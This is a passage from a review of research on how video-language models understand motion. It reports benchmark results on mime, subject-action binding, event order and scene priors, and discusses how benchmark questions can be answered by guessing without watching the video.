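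To find out what the models were using from the frames, the researchers reversed the frame order for four of the models and, in a separate test, showed them only one frame from the middle of each film. The table gives the average intention scores.

| What the models saw | Coaxing, mocking or deceiving | Chasing or following | Random drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 frames in order | 2.65 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
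| 16 frames reversed | 2.56 | 1.96 | 0.81 |
| One frame | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1.48 |

From a single frame, the models gave the coaxing films about three quarters of the intention score they gave the full sequence. Two triangles near an enclosure may suggest a story even when nothing moves, much as a golf course suggests a swing. But the models also rated random drifting as more intentional when they saw only one frame. The difference between the coaxing and random films shrank from 1.67 points to 0.48, so the full sequence did help the models tell them apart. The direction of the sequence seemed not to matter, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A reversed film may still show two triangles interacting on purpose, and there are no human scores for the reversed versions.

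The comparison with adults is somewhat less certain because language models scored the nine models' descriptions, while human raters had scored the adults'. The judge models gave suitable scores to 14 examples from the earlier research, but nobody checked their scores for the nine models' descriptions against human ratings. Like the original human raters, the judge models knew which kind of film each description was about.

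The paper's other experiment, the Director Task, involves no movement. Each scene is a picture of coloured blocks on a table, with one block hidden from a "director" on the far side. If the director asks for the largest block, the right choice is the largest one the director can see. The models correctly identified which blocks the director could see on 71.3% of trials, but chose the right block to move on only 12.0%. Gemini 3.0 Pro chose correctly in all 12 scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and the other seven models in none. So a model can identify what someone else sees and still fail to use that information, which also matters for questions about beliefs.

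### Could the models just be unfamiliar with such videos?

Dots and triangles are rare in training footage, so a model might fail to recognise a figure made of dots sweeping a floor, yet easily follow the same movement in a video of a kitchen.

People have less trouble with unfamiliar pictures. In *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026), Kumar and Giese taught 22 people to label ordinary videos of five activities, including push-ups and lunges. They then tested them on two kinds of video they hadn't been trained on. In one, a field of dense noise moved as the original picture did. In the other, scattered dots followed the original movement while other dots flickered in the background. Participants correctly labelled 98.9% of the ordinary videos, 84.0% of the noise videos and 78.7% of the dot videos, compared with 20% expected by chance. They had already seen the ordinary versions of the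 test clips, which may have helped.

Standard video classifiers did far worse. TimeSformer, which also did badly when Kobayashi and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, got 93.9% of the ordinary videos right but only 24.0% of the noise videos and 20.5% of the dot videos. Kumar and Giese also built a network with a separate pathway for optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves between frames. Like TimeSformer, it had never trained on noise or dots, but it scored 94.8% on the ordinary videos, 68.4% on the noise videos and 64.3% on the dot videos. When they removed the flow pathway, its scores dropped to 24.9% on noise and 19.7% on dots.

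These results suggest why unfamiliarity hurts some systems more than others. A noise video looks nothing like the original, but its optical flow is similar, so the flow pathway still receives familiar input. A network that detects movement only through changes in people's appearance receives none. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) found a similar contrast. Recordings from a macaque's visual cortex still revealed the direction of motion after the researchers removed the objects' appearance, but the internal features of video networks no longer did. However, neither study tested video-language models, and five activities are a small sample.

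*Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that recent video-language models can use movement in unfamiliar pictures. It tested 11 open models on simulated clips with plain backgrounds, showing things like turning gears, cups that swap places, and shapes that chase one another. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 55.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.1% for always giving the most common answer.

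Hanif and colleagues then showed five of the models only the last frame of each clip. On a scale where 0 is the score for always giving the most common answer and 100 is perfect, Qwen3.8-27B and two Gemma 4 models lost 14 to 15 points, Molmo2-8B lost 6.2, and InternVideo2.5-8B lost 1.7. Some of these losses may have come from objects that were no longer visible at the end. But two of three models also lost about 10 points when they saw 16 frames in random order, which contained the same objects as the ordered frames.

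Current models can read some movement, but much less well than people, who scored 91.2% on a sample of the questions, compared with 61.1% for the best model. The clips contain no human bodies, so a model could do well on them and still misread a gesture.

Removing a person's appearance may also make a test unfairly hard, because people often combine shape and movement. In *What Can Human Minimal Videos Tell Us About Dynamic Recognition Models?*, Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman (2021) cut clips down until people could barely recognise the action and the object involved. The smallest recognisable versions had two frames, each about 20 pixels wide on average, and 71% of viewers recognised them. Removing one frame reduced this to 16%, and slightly cropping both frames or lowering their resolution reduced it to 29%. A fairer test would therefore remove the objects and the place but keep the body.

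### Mime

Mime removes the objects and setting from an action. A mime can act out a basketball shot with no ball, hoop or court, but viewers still see the whole body, which is much more familiar than a set of dots.

In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025), Cho, Lin and colleagues recorded two actors with motion capture and transferred 86 of their performances to animated characters, which let them change the background without changing the movement. The models chose from four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

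| Viewer | Blank background | Matching background | Misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3% | 68.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.5% | 68.6% | 32.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 31.4% | 57.0% | 22.1% |
| Phi-3.5 | 29.1% | 73.3% | 31.4% |
| People | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% |

Phi-3.5 was close to chance on a blank background but had the highest model score when the background matched the action. It probably got most of those answers from the background. Gemini 1.5 Flash used the movement, since it scored twice the chance rate without a background, but its score fell 15 points when the background was misleading. For example, when a character mimed climbing in front of a concert hall, it answered that the character was conducting an orchestra. The background made almost no difference to people's scores.

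Every model scored nearly 100% on ordinary footage of the same kinds of action, with the usual objects and places. Some of that footage may have been in their training data, and the animated characters are still somewhat unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity with the task also mattered for at least one model. When Cho and colleagues showed GPT-4o mini three solved examples, its multiple-choice score on blank backgrounds rose from 41.9% to 74.4%. The examples didn't help when it had to name the action without options, where its score went from 11.6% to 9.3%. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained less than five points from the examples on the multiple-choice questions.

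Cho and colleagues also read Gemini 1.5 Flash's descriptions of the mimes on blank backgrounds. The descriptions were only partly correct in 54% of cases and completely wrong in 16%. In another 13%, the model described the movement correctly but misidentified the action, for example calling a baseball pitch bowling. Most of its errors therefore began with misreading the body's movement.

Using real performers avoids the problem with animated characters. For the benchmark *MimeQA*, Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025) collected 221 mime videos from YouTube, about eight hours in total. They discarded 120 that lacked a plot, were too hard to understand or relied on language, and wrote 806 questions about the remaining 101. The questions cover three levels: the imaginary object or activity the mime is showing; feelings, intentions and causes within a scene; and the video as a whole, such as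 how a relationship changed or what the characters believe.

People scored 86.0%, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 38.3% and most models scored between about 20% and 31%. The answers were open-ended, so GPT-4o graded them, and it agreed with a human grader on 92% of a sample. The models did worst on the imaginary objects and activities. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 28.4% of these and the four open models identified between 6.6% and 9.5%, compared with 89.8% for people.

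Higher scores on the broader questions don't necessarily mean that a model understood the performance. InternVL2.5 answered 43.7% of the questions about social judgement correctly without the video and 33.3% with it. Across all the questions, the video raised its score only from 20.6% to 21.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 15.5% to 38.3%, so it clearly used the video, but faces, costumes and written signs may have helped as well as movement. It scored 44.8% on videos with meaningful text in the picture and 31.8% on those without.

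Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues sorted Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on 20 of the videos by cause:

| Cause of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Misidentifying an imaginary object | 40.2% |
| Missing a subtle social signal | 23.8% |
| Answering from the wording of the question | 15.6% |
| Inventing a story unrelated to the video | 13.9% |
| Other | 6.6% |

In one video, a girl throws an imaginary firecracker and a boy falls down. The model said that a flower pot had hit him, and with the wrong object it could hardly explain the fall correctly. In another, surgeons use their phones during an operation and leave one inside the patient, who dies. When asked how the surgeons' actions fitted with their professionalism, the model praised them for performing surgery and mourning the patient. The performance showed unprofessional behavior, but the model gave an answer that would be a reasonable guess about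 surgeons in general.

Mime is an imperfect test of whether a model can follow movement. A viewer has to imagine the missing object as well as see the gesture, and the videos last up to ten minutes, so a model that samples few frames may miss the gesture. Small-scale training on mime did not solve the problem. Training the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 80% of the benchmark raised its score on the remaining questions from 22.5% to 26.6%. It improved greatly on questions about intentions and about events across the whole video, but its score on imaginary objects and activities stayed at 7.1%.

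## What models describe well: settings and clothing before actions, actors and order

Unlike mime, ordinary footage such as a television comedy shows the room, the furniture and the clothes along with the movement, so researchers can ask about each separately and see where a model begins to fail. A model that relies on static cues should do well on anything visible in a single frame, and worse on which action took place, who performed it and what came first. The results mostly match this prediction, although small details of clothing are as hard as many actions.

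### Rooms and clothes

*MESH* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from TVQA+, a set of annotated clips from television series. The test's multiple-choice questions have one true option and three false ones, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

For the setting, a model picks the object that appears in the clip. For people, it picks the right description of someone on screen. Coarse descriptions give only the person's gender and the type and colour of a garment, such as a green T-shirt. Fine descriptions add sleeves, collar, pockets, shade and glasses. Their false options copy the garment and colour of someone in the clip, so only the small details differ. For actions, each option pairs a person with an action. The false options either describe a similar action that didn't happen or give one person's action to someone else in the clip.

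The table shows the results for two open and three closed models, all from 2024, with 32 frames per clip.

| Model | Object in the room | Coarse clothing | Fine clothing | Similar action | Swapped actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 94.9% | 94.0% | 74.8% | 86.4% | 74.6% |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 92.3% | 92.8% | 67.4% | 84.6% | 68.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.8% | 91.2% | 77.3% | 73.0% | 64.3% |
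| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 80.1% | 56.5% | 81.0% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.8% | 74.5% | 57.9% | 67.5% | 46.4% |

The models did well on rooms, but the questions about objects are easier than they look because the false options are typical of other places, such as a whiteboard when the clip shows a living room. A model that recognises the living room can rule out the whiteboard without looking for it, so here the scene prior leads to the right answer. The questions would be harder if the false options suited the room, such as a lamp when the living room has none.

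A single well-chosen frame was also enough for these questions. LLaVA-Video-7B, a smaller version of the model in the table, scored 92.7% with one frame and 92.1% with 32. The extra frames raised its score on the questions about actions from 60.1% to 82.3%. Still, 60.1% is far above chance, so one frame was enough to answer many of those questions too.

Models describe appearance well, except for fine details of clothing. InternVL2.5-78B scored about 19 points lower on fine descriptions than on coarse ones, and every model except Claude did worse on fine clothing details than on similar actions. A failure to track movement can't explain this, because a collar doesn't move. Yang and colleagues suggest that pooling discards small details and that training captions rarely go beyond gender and colour. Pooling would affect small details of clothing, such as a collar, much as it affects those of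 actions, such as a fist.

Yang and colleagues also divided all their questions into basic and advanced. InternVL2.5-78B scored 90.1% on the basic questions and 73.4% on the advanced ones, and GPT-4o scored 83.8% and 58.7%. These totals are weak evidence about movement, because the advanced group mixes questions about pockets and glasses with questions about similar actions and swapped actors.

The scores for similar actions are probably too high. In one example, the true action is walking into a room and the "similar" one is jumping outside it, which a model could rule out from a single frame. Yang and colleagues also discarded false options worded too much like the true one. A test of whether a model can recognise a movement needs false actions that look plausible in a still picture.

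### Actions that share a setting

Yadav, Salehi and colleagues designed *VideoNet* (2026) to meet this requirement. It covers 1,000 actions from 37 fields, including basketball, figure skating and crochet. On its multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.9% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 45.0%.

An earlier draft of the benchmark, which asked yes/no questions, shows how much the choice of false actions matters. An alley-oop dunk and a free throw both happen on a basketball court, but a player standing at the free-throw line looks very different from one hanging from the rim. In an alley-oop, a player catches a pass in the air and dunks it, while in a put-back dunk the player dunks the rebound of a missed shot. The two end in much the same way, so a viewer has to see where the ball came from to tell them apart.

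| Viewer | Random action from the same field | Closely related action |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 69.0% |
| People with a written definition | 81.5% | 69.1% |
| People with a definition and three example videos | 93.5% | 82.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%. When the false action was closely related to the true one, the models' scores fell by about seven or eight points, while the scores of people given only a definition fell by more than twelve. GPT-5 scored 71.5% on the closely related actions, slightly higher than these people. But most of the people had probably never heard of many of the actions, so this doesn't show that models recognize movement as well as people do. Watching three examples raised people's scores by 13.6 points and GPT-5's by one. In the 2026 version, examples raised a Qwen model's score by 7.0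 points and lowered Gemini's by 4.8.

The closed models seemed to know what the actions look like, since giving GPT-5 a written definition left its score almost unchanged, at 71.4%. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly explained that in a Biellmann spin, a skater pulls one leg up from behind and holds it above the head by the blade. It then reported that the skater in the video had grabbed the blade, which she never did. Yadav and colleagues attribute most failures of the closed models to errors of this kind. The ice rink gave no reason to expect a Biellmann spin over any other spin, but the question named one. So a model can fill in missing movement from the question as well as from the scene.

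Static cues still accounted for much of what the models got right. GPT-5 scored 66.0% from the middle frame alone, and the rest of the video added only 5.5 points. It scored 88.4% on food and drink, where ingredients and tools stay in view, and 68.3% on sports. The low sampling rate may have contributed, since the GPT models received one frame per second and half of the clips last five seconds or less. But doubling the rate raised GPT-4.1's score only from 69.0% to 69.8%.

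### Who did what

When several people are in view, a model must recognise the actions and also assign each one to the person who performs it, which is called subject-action binding. Suppose a man in a blue jacket walks into a room where a man in a grey T-shirt is sitting on a sofa. A true caption reads "The man in the blue jacket walks in while the man in the grey T-shirt sits", and a false caption swaps the two men.

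Both captions mention the same room, men and actions. A model could detect all of these perfectly, tick them off one by one, and find that every item in both captions is present. It would then have no reason to prefer the true caption. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two:

P(true | video) / P(swapped | video) = [P(video | true) / P(video | swapped)] × [P(true | room) / P(swapped | room)]

The last factor is the scene prior. A living room gives no reason to expect one man rather than the other to be the one walking in, so this factor equals one and drops out. A model that accepts the swapped caption is therefore making an error that the place can't explain. (Clothing still could. If the seated man were the one wearing a coat, a model might guess that he had just arrived.)

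A model may not need to follow the movement either. One frame of a blue jacket in the doorway would be enough, as long as the model links the jacket to the doorway rather than just detecting both somewhere in the picture. Poor binding, the failure to make such links, is therefore a separate weakness that can produce a wrong answer even when the model has recognised both actions.

*VELOCITI* (Saravanan, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested binding on ten-second film clips. The researchers gave a model the clip and one caption at a time and asked whether the caption was true. Under their strict rule, the model scores a point only if it accepts the true caption and rejects an altered one. As with UNSCENE's paired questions, random guessing scores 25% and always saying "yes" scores zero.

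In one clip, a man in grey trousers spins on one leg near a parking lot. One altered caption attributes the spin to an invented "warrior in brown", and another attributes it to another man in the clip, who wears a black hat. Saravanan and colleagues altered actions in the same two ways, replacing the correct action with an invented one or with one performed by someone else in the clip. They also reversed the order of events. The scores below come from 150 pairs of captions per test.

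| Viewer | Absent person | Other person in clip | Absent action | Other person's action | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.1% | 49.7% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.7% | 44.7% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 32.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 64.0% | 46.7% | 30.7% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 56.0% | 29.3% | 30.0% | 35.3% | 1.3% |
| People | 91.5% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 91.5% | 100% |

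The first two columns show that models score between 10 and 27 points lower when the task requires binding an action to the right person, while people score no lower. A model can reject the warrior in brown by detecting that there is no such person, but rejecting the man in the black hat requires determining that he isn't the one spinning.

The table shows less clearly whether actions are harder than people. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 64.0% with an absent person and 30.7% with an absent action, but GPT-4o scored about 55% on both. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because a language model chose the absent actions to be plausible, such as chasing a man instead of greeting him, whereas the absent people could be anyone. LLaVA-OneVision-72B was better at rejecting actions that someone else in the clip had performed than plausible actions that nobody had performed, as expected if it judges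 captions partly by how likely they sound.

Swapping actors in *MESH* lowered accuracy similarly. GPT-4o chose the right option 81.0% of the time when the false ones contained similar actions, but 44.3% when they contained swapped actors. There was a similar drop for speech, even though it's a single action that needs no fine distinction between movements. InternVL2.5-78B chose the right option 94.9% of the time when the false ones described speakers from other clips, but 72.8% when they described silent people in the same clip.

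Some results in *MESH* go against the idea that models recognise clothes better than actions. GPT-4o scored 80.6% when the false options borrowed an action from another clip, but 63.5% when they borrowed a person. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they joined four or five UCF101 clips into one video. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 95.5% with borrowed actions, 76.6% with borrowed people and 60.6% with swapped actors. They suggest that actions are more noticeable, so models rely on them and ignore the clothes. The settings may also help, because each UCF101 clip has its own place and equipment. A model could reject a false action like playing billiards because there is no table, and so appear good at recognising actions when it had relied on the scene.

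Strict scoring can also make binding look worse than it is. Much of GPT-4o's shortfall on *VELOCITI* came from failing to confirm what had happened, since it accepted only 64.5% of the true captions. Even when the false caption came from a different clip, GPT-4o scored just 63.3%. Qwen2-VL-72B, by contrast, accepted 85.2% of the true captions but then rejected only 36.4% of their altered versions.

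The models did much better when given both captions together. Saravanan and colleagues asked each question twice, once with the captions in each order, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. Guessing would again score 25%. GPT-4o reached 68.6% and LLaVA-OneVision-72B reached 75.0%, compared with averages of 46.2% and 44.5% under the strict rule. In the example of the two men, a model might give the true caption a 70% chance of being right and the swapped one 60%. It would then pick the true caption when given both, but answer "yes" to each one separately. Many binding failures could be of this kind, where the model has some evidence about who did what but not enough to reject a caption whose parts are all present. Molmo-2 showed a similar gap on everyday actions. It chose well among options but had difficulty rejecting a single false one.

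### What happened first

Reversing the order of two events leaves the people, their clothes, the place and both actions unchanged, so most static cues don't help tell the two orders apart. In *VELOCITI*, the reversed captions have the form "First B, then A". People got every pair right, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaVA-OneVision-72B got about half, and Qwen2-VL-72B got 1.3%, far below chance. Qwen2-VL-72B accepted most true captions, so it probably accepted both orders nearly every time.

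LLaVA-OneVision-72B was more sensitive to order than its strict score suggests. On the full set of captions, it scored 46.5% under the strict rule, but it gave the true order a higher probability than the reversed one in 81.9% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

Yang and colleagues asked six small models to put three events in order, choosing from four possible sequences. One question involved a man holding up a fork, a woman putting her hand in her purse and the same woman knocking on a door. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 51.5%, InternVL2.5-8B scored 39.3% and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 38.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models received 64 frames spread across the video, and the set of questions was small. A model could also choose the wrong order because of a binding error, such as attributing the knock on the door to someone else.

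*ViSTa* avoids this problem because only one person or character acts in each of its multi-step tasks. In *ViSTa Dataset*, Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024) collected more than 4,000 videos from real rooms, a simulated home and the video game Minecraft, showing tasks of one to eight steps. In the permutation problems, a model has to match each video to the right description when all the descriptions contain the same steps in different orders.

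In tests, GPT-4o and two models that match pictures or video to text, CLIP and ViCLIP, all recognised objects well. CLIP and ViCLIP had more trouble with actions and with an object's state, such as whether a drawer was open. One problem contrasts a video of someone heating a banana in a microwave with a video of someone putting it in without turning the microwave on. Both videos show the banana and the microwave, so recognising them doesn't help tell the videos apart. Even GPT-4o struggled with complex actions like heating.

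On the permutation problems, CLIP and ViCLIP barely beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. This was inevitable for CLIP because Wybitul and colleagues averaged its vectors for 32 frames, which discards the order of the frames. GPT-4o did better, but its score began to drop after four steps and was about half its original value at eight.

The models did better when the descriptions differed in their steps as well as their order, and GPT-4o and CLIP kept most of their performance up to eight steps. CLIP can't have used the order, so it must have relied on what was visible. A video that includes a banana matches a description that mentions one, whatever happened to the banana. A test with many steps can therefore seem to measure how well models understand sequence when it mostly measures object recognition.

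GPT-4o's result is somewhat hard to interpret. The model received only 16 frames, or two per step in the longest tasks. It also had to describe the frames, write a summary and then compare the summary with each description, so it could have lost the order while writing. Some permutations are also easier than others. In one video, someone puts a fork in the sink, turns on the water and picks the fork up again. In its reordered pair, they pick the fork up first, put it back and then turn on the water. The first video ends with the fork in a hand and the second with it in the sink, so the last frame alone could be enough to tell them apart.

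### What models mention without being asked

A question about the mug on the table is itself a clue that the mug matters. A request for a description gives no such clue, so the model may leave out a movement that it would have identified correctly if asked. It may also describe a movement that, if asked directly, it would have said didn't happen.

*CAPability* (2025), a benchmark for captions, separates leaving something out from getting it wrong. For each kind of content, a caption can be correct, wrong or silent. The hit rate is the share of captions that mention the content at all, precision is the share of those mentions that are correct, and recall is the share of all captions that are correct about it. It follows that

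recall = hit rate × precision

Suppose a model describes 100 clips, mentions the main action in 40 and gets it right in 30. Its hit rate is 40%, its precision 75% and its recall 30%. A second model that mentions the action every time and gets it right in 50 clips has lower precision but higher recall, both at 50%. Neither precision nor recall shows whether the first model could have identified the 60 actions it left out, so testing that requires asking it about them directly.

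In a *MESH* example that combines the two approaches, a model was asked to describe a comedy clip in detail, including all the characters and their actions. Its long answer lists 13 garments, from a red jacket to maroon trousers, and uses the word "background" seven times, often to say that nothing there has changed. It describes the people mostly as sitting, standing, talking, gesturing or holding things. A man in a grey shirt is holding a mug, and a few sentences later he "now holds a remote control". The description leaves out that he put the mug down on the table in between, and when asked directly whether he had done so, the model said no.

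In this case, the model left out an action that it also failed to see, or at least to confirm. Yang and colleagues conclude that models tend to leave out content they are unsure about. That seems plausible, and it would make descriptions suggest a better grasp of the video than the model has. But a single description can't show how common this is, and a model could also leave out someone putting down a mug because the action seems unimportant.

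Few studies directly count how much models write about actions and how much about appearance. Two large benchmarks focus on motion and don't compare it with appearance. *FAVOR-Bench* (2025) has 8,184 questions about 1,776 videos and also grades free descriptions of the motion. MotionBench has 8,052 questions about 5,385 videos, and some of the questions are about the order of actions. *MotionSight* (2025) uses MotionBench to test a method for improving motion understanding. The free descriptions of UNSCENE clips received a single grade that doesn't separate omissions from errors.

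Captions in *Sekai2* (2026), a video collection for training models that simulate interactive worlds, average 19 words on the subject's motion and 32 on the static scene. However, every caption has a required field for each, so the lengths partly reflect the template. A proper measurement would require people to list the actions and garments in the same clips, count how many of each a model mentions unprompted, and then ask the model about the rest.

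Some developers already try to prevent captions that name a familiar activity instead of describing the movement. *Movens-Zero* (2026), which uses videos of people to train models of humanoid motion, includes the captioning instruction "Do not substitute a familiar activity name for the motion actually shown". Captions should say "raises an object to the ear" instead of "makes a call", and describe visible contact instead of its presumed purpose. The instructions suggest that the developers expected this error, but include no figures on how often it occurs or how well the wording prevents it.

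## Why high scores on video tests can hide the failure

Video tests contain many more clips in which the setting suggests the right answer than clips in which it misleads, and an overall score combines the two. To interpret that score, readers need to know how many questions a model could have answered without tracking the action.

### Three ways to guess

Suppose a clip shows a man in a kitchen who opens the fridge, takes out the milk and pours a glass. The question is "What does the man do after he opens the fridge?" The options are pouring a glass of milk, ironing a shirt, changing a tyre and watering a plant.

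A model can guess the answer from the wording without seeing the kitchen, because milk is the only option related to a fridge.

A model that does look at the video can guess the answer from one frame. A still picture of the man holding the carton rules out the other three options. Even a picture of the empty kitchen would make the milk the best guess, and a model that chooses it for that reason is relying on the scene prior.

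A model can also look at every frame but ignore their order. Although the question uses the word "after", only one of the four actions happens in the clip. A model that finds milk flowing into a glass in any frame can therefore pick the right option, even if the frames are shuffled.

The test's author could improve the item by listing four things the man does in the clip, such as taking out the milk, pouring it, drinking it and washing the glass. A model could then no longer answer just by spotting an action somewhere in the frames. But people usually take something out right after they open a fridge, so the model could still guess from the usual order of events.

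*Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) sorts test questions in much the same way, into those a language model can answer without the video, those that need the frames but not their order, and those that need the order. *Lost in Time* (2025), which introduced the TVBench benchmark, found that models could solve the most widely used video tests without much reasoning about time because single frames often held enough information, the wording of the questions revealed too much, and general knowledge was enough to answer many of them.

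### How many benchmarks allow guessing

In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model can score by guessing on 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. They sampled up to 300 questions from each and gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the full task, usually with 32 frames. They then gave models less of the task at each successive level. A benchmark failed a level if a model with that restricted input came within five percentage points of the full-video score. The table counts each benchmark once, at the most restricted level it failed.

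| What the models received | Benchmarks that failed |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| Question and options, no video | 13 |
| Answers to other test questions, no video | 5 |
| One frame, or captions of separate frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Failed no level | 38 |

So 35 of the 115 tests failed before any model was shown video. One was ExAct, which asks for expert comments on how well people perform physical skills. Claude Opus 5 was given only the five answer options and chose the correct one in 240 of 300 cases. In one question about shooting a ball, the correct option was the only one that said "participant" instead of "player".

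A benchmark can also fail a level because its questions are too hard. If even the full-video model barely beats chance, a model that guesses will come within five points of it. Song and colleagues note that this was common among the benchmarks that failed on options alone.

A single picture can also do less than the 27 failures at the frame level suggest. Among the 78 benchmarks with complete results at this level, one frame came close enough to the full-video score on only 8, while captions did so on 23. A captioning model had described each of the 32 frames separately, and Claude Opus 5 read the descriptions in order, so it had a rough sequence of events even though it could not see movement directly.

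Newer benchmarks were easier to pass without seeing any of the video. Of the benchmarks released up to 2024, 19% failed before the frame level, compared with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that language models, which now help write many questions, leave clues in the text.

Benchmarks differ greatly in which kind of guess they allow, as these results for Qwen3-VL-8B illustrate:

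| Benchmark | Chance | No video | One frame | Shuffled frames | Frames in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAU-Bench | 25% | 95% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| CAViAR | 32% | 26% | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| EgoSchema | 20% | 36% | 59% | 76% | 78% |
| TVBench | 33% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

On VAU-Bench, the text was enough to answer nearly every question. On CAViAR, which covers road accidents, the model needed one frame and gained nothing from the rest. On EgoSchema, which uses three-minute first-person videos, the model did better with more frames, but their order hardly mattered. Frame order made a large difference only on TVBench, where the model did little better than chance without it.

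EgoSchema is more typical of video benchmarks than TVBench is. Across 51 benchmarks, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled. They kept more than 90% on six of the 15 benchmarks whose developers said they tested reasoning about time.

In *Video-Oasis*, Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026) audited 14 benchmarks question by question. In five tests, they removed the video or replaced it with a transcript of the sound, captions, the middle frame or shuffled frames. In a sixth, a model that ignores time matched individual frames to the question. They treated a question as guessable if all three models in any one test got it right. After some human checks, they discarded 54% of the 24,416 questions.

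Luck accounts for part of that figure. With four options, three models that guess at random all answer correctly on one question in 64, and over six tests this adds up to about 9% of questions. Under a looser rule, where one correct answer from any model was enough, 92.7% of questions counted as guessable. That number means very little, because 18 random guesses include at least one correct answer more than 99% of the time.

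On the remaining questions, GPT-4o scored 27.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.7%, where chance was about 26%. Lim and colleagues conclude that most current models barely beat guessing. But they had removed the questions that models found easiest, so low scores are unsurprising.

### When the video makes the answer worse

On four of the benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited, the better of two models answering without video scored higher than the model given the full video. The two scores could come from different models, so the gap may partly reflect one model being better at guessing. Song and colleagues also compared the same model's answers with and without video. On LongTimeScope, a test with very long videos, the model got 71 questions right only without the video and 24 right only with it. On VideoOdyssey, the numbers were 73 and 43.

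Sparse sampling is a likely cause on LongTimeScope, where scores kept rising as frames were added, up to 1,024. With only 32 frames, the model may see nothing relevant and replace a good guess with an answer based on something that happens to be in view. The video also made the model get some questions wrong on tests where it helped overall. On TVBench, 107 answers were right only with the video and 31 only without it, although some of those 31 were probably lucky guesses.

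### Controls that a test needs

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) recommends comparing a model's score with its scores on text alone, a single frame and shuffled frames. Reversed videos and paired items are stricter controls because they change the right answer.

The no-video control measures how much the wording gives away. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, applied it to each question separately:

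gap = (1 if right with the video, otherwise 0) − (1 if right with a black screen, otherwise 0)

The average gap is the difference between a model's scores with and without the video. Lee tested three older open models on Video-MME, a general benchmark. The video added 38 to 46 points on questions about attributes such as appearance, 21 to 32 on recognising actions, and at most 9 on reasoning about time. This fits the pattern of models describing appearance better than events. But a gap near zero can mean either that the model didn't need the video or that it couldn't find the answer there.

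The single-frame control measures how well the action can be guessed from the setting, clothes, objects and posture. For the man in the kitchen, one frame showing the carton would be enough. But the result depends on which frame is used, since the middle frame might show only a closed fridge.

Shuffling a video's frames removes their order but keeps everything in them visible. Across 16 open models, Lee found that the correct order added almost nothing to accuracy. The questions may not have required order, so this result doesn't show that the models can't use it. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models Lee tested, lost 13 points on TVBench when its frames were shuffled.

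A right answer from shuffled frames doesn't prove that a question doesn't depend on their order, either. In *Video-Oasis*, people reviewed 1,758 questions that models had answered correctly from shuffled frames but not in any of the other five tests. They judged that 804 of these questions required the order of the frames, including one about what a baseball umpire did after the second ball. The models may have been lucky, guessed the usual sequence, or worked out the order from the pictures, which is possible in the milk clip because the glass gets fuller.

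When a clip of a man pouring milk is played backwards, the milk rises out of the glass and into the carton. A model that still says he is pouring a drink has described what normally happens, not what the clip shows. *TempCompass* (2024) used reversed clips to test whether models can tell direction. This test works only for actions that look different backwards, so it would not work well for stirring, which looks almost the same in both directions.

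Paired items are the most general control. The model answers the same question about two clips that show the same place, people and objects but have different correct answers, and it gets credit only if both answers are right. A model that gives the same answer both times scores zero, as it would under Saravanan and colleagues' strict rule for captions.

On *TimeBlind* (2026), a benchmark of such pairs, GPT-5 scored 1.5% on the strict measure without the video and 3.0% with shuffled frames. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced another paired benchmark, on which all the models tested fell to chance or below when given only text, one frame or shuffled frames. A high score on tests like these is much better evidence of tracking than a high score on EgoSchema.

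### Whether the model actually guessed

A high score on guessable questions doesn't show that the model guessed. A person could guess that the man pours milk and still have watched him do it. The audits measure only whether the questions can be guessed. Even a model that answers correctly both with and without the video may have used the video when it had one.

Reversed and paired clips can show whether a model is guessing or observing, because the two lead to different answers. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) similarly rearranged segments of cooking videos so that, for example, the food was served before it was cooked. They asked which action came first, which came last or what the order was, using prompts whose wording suggested the usual order. They also used black screens and unrelated videos,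 for which the right response was to report that the video was blank or that the action wasn't there.

| Viewer | Rearranged video | Blank video | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 8.5% | 72.4% |
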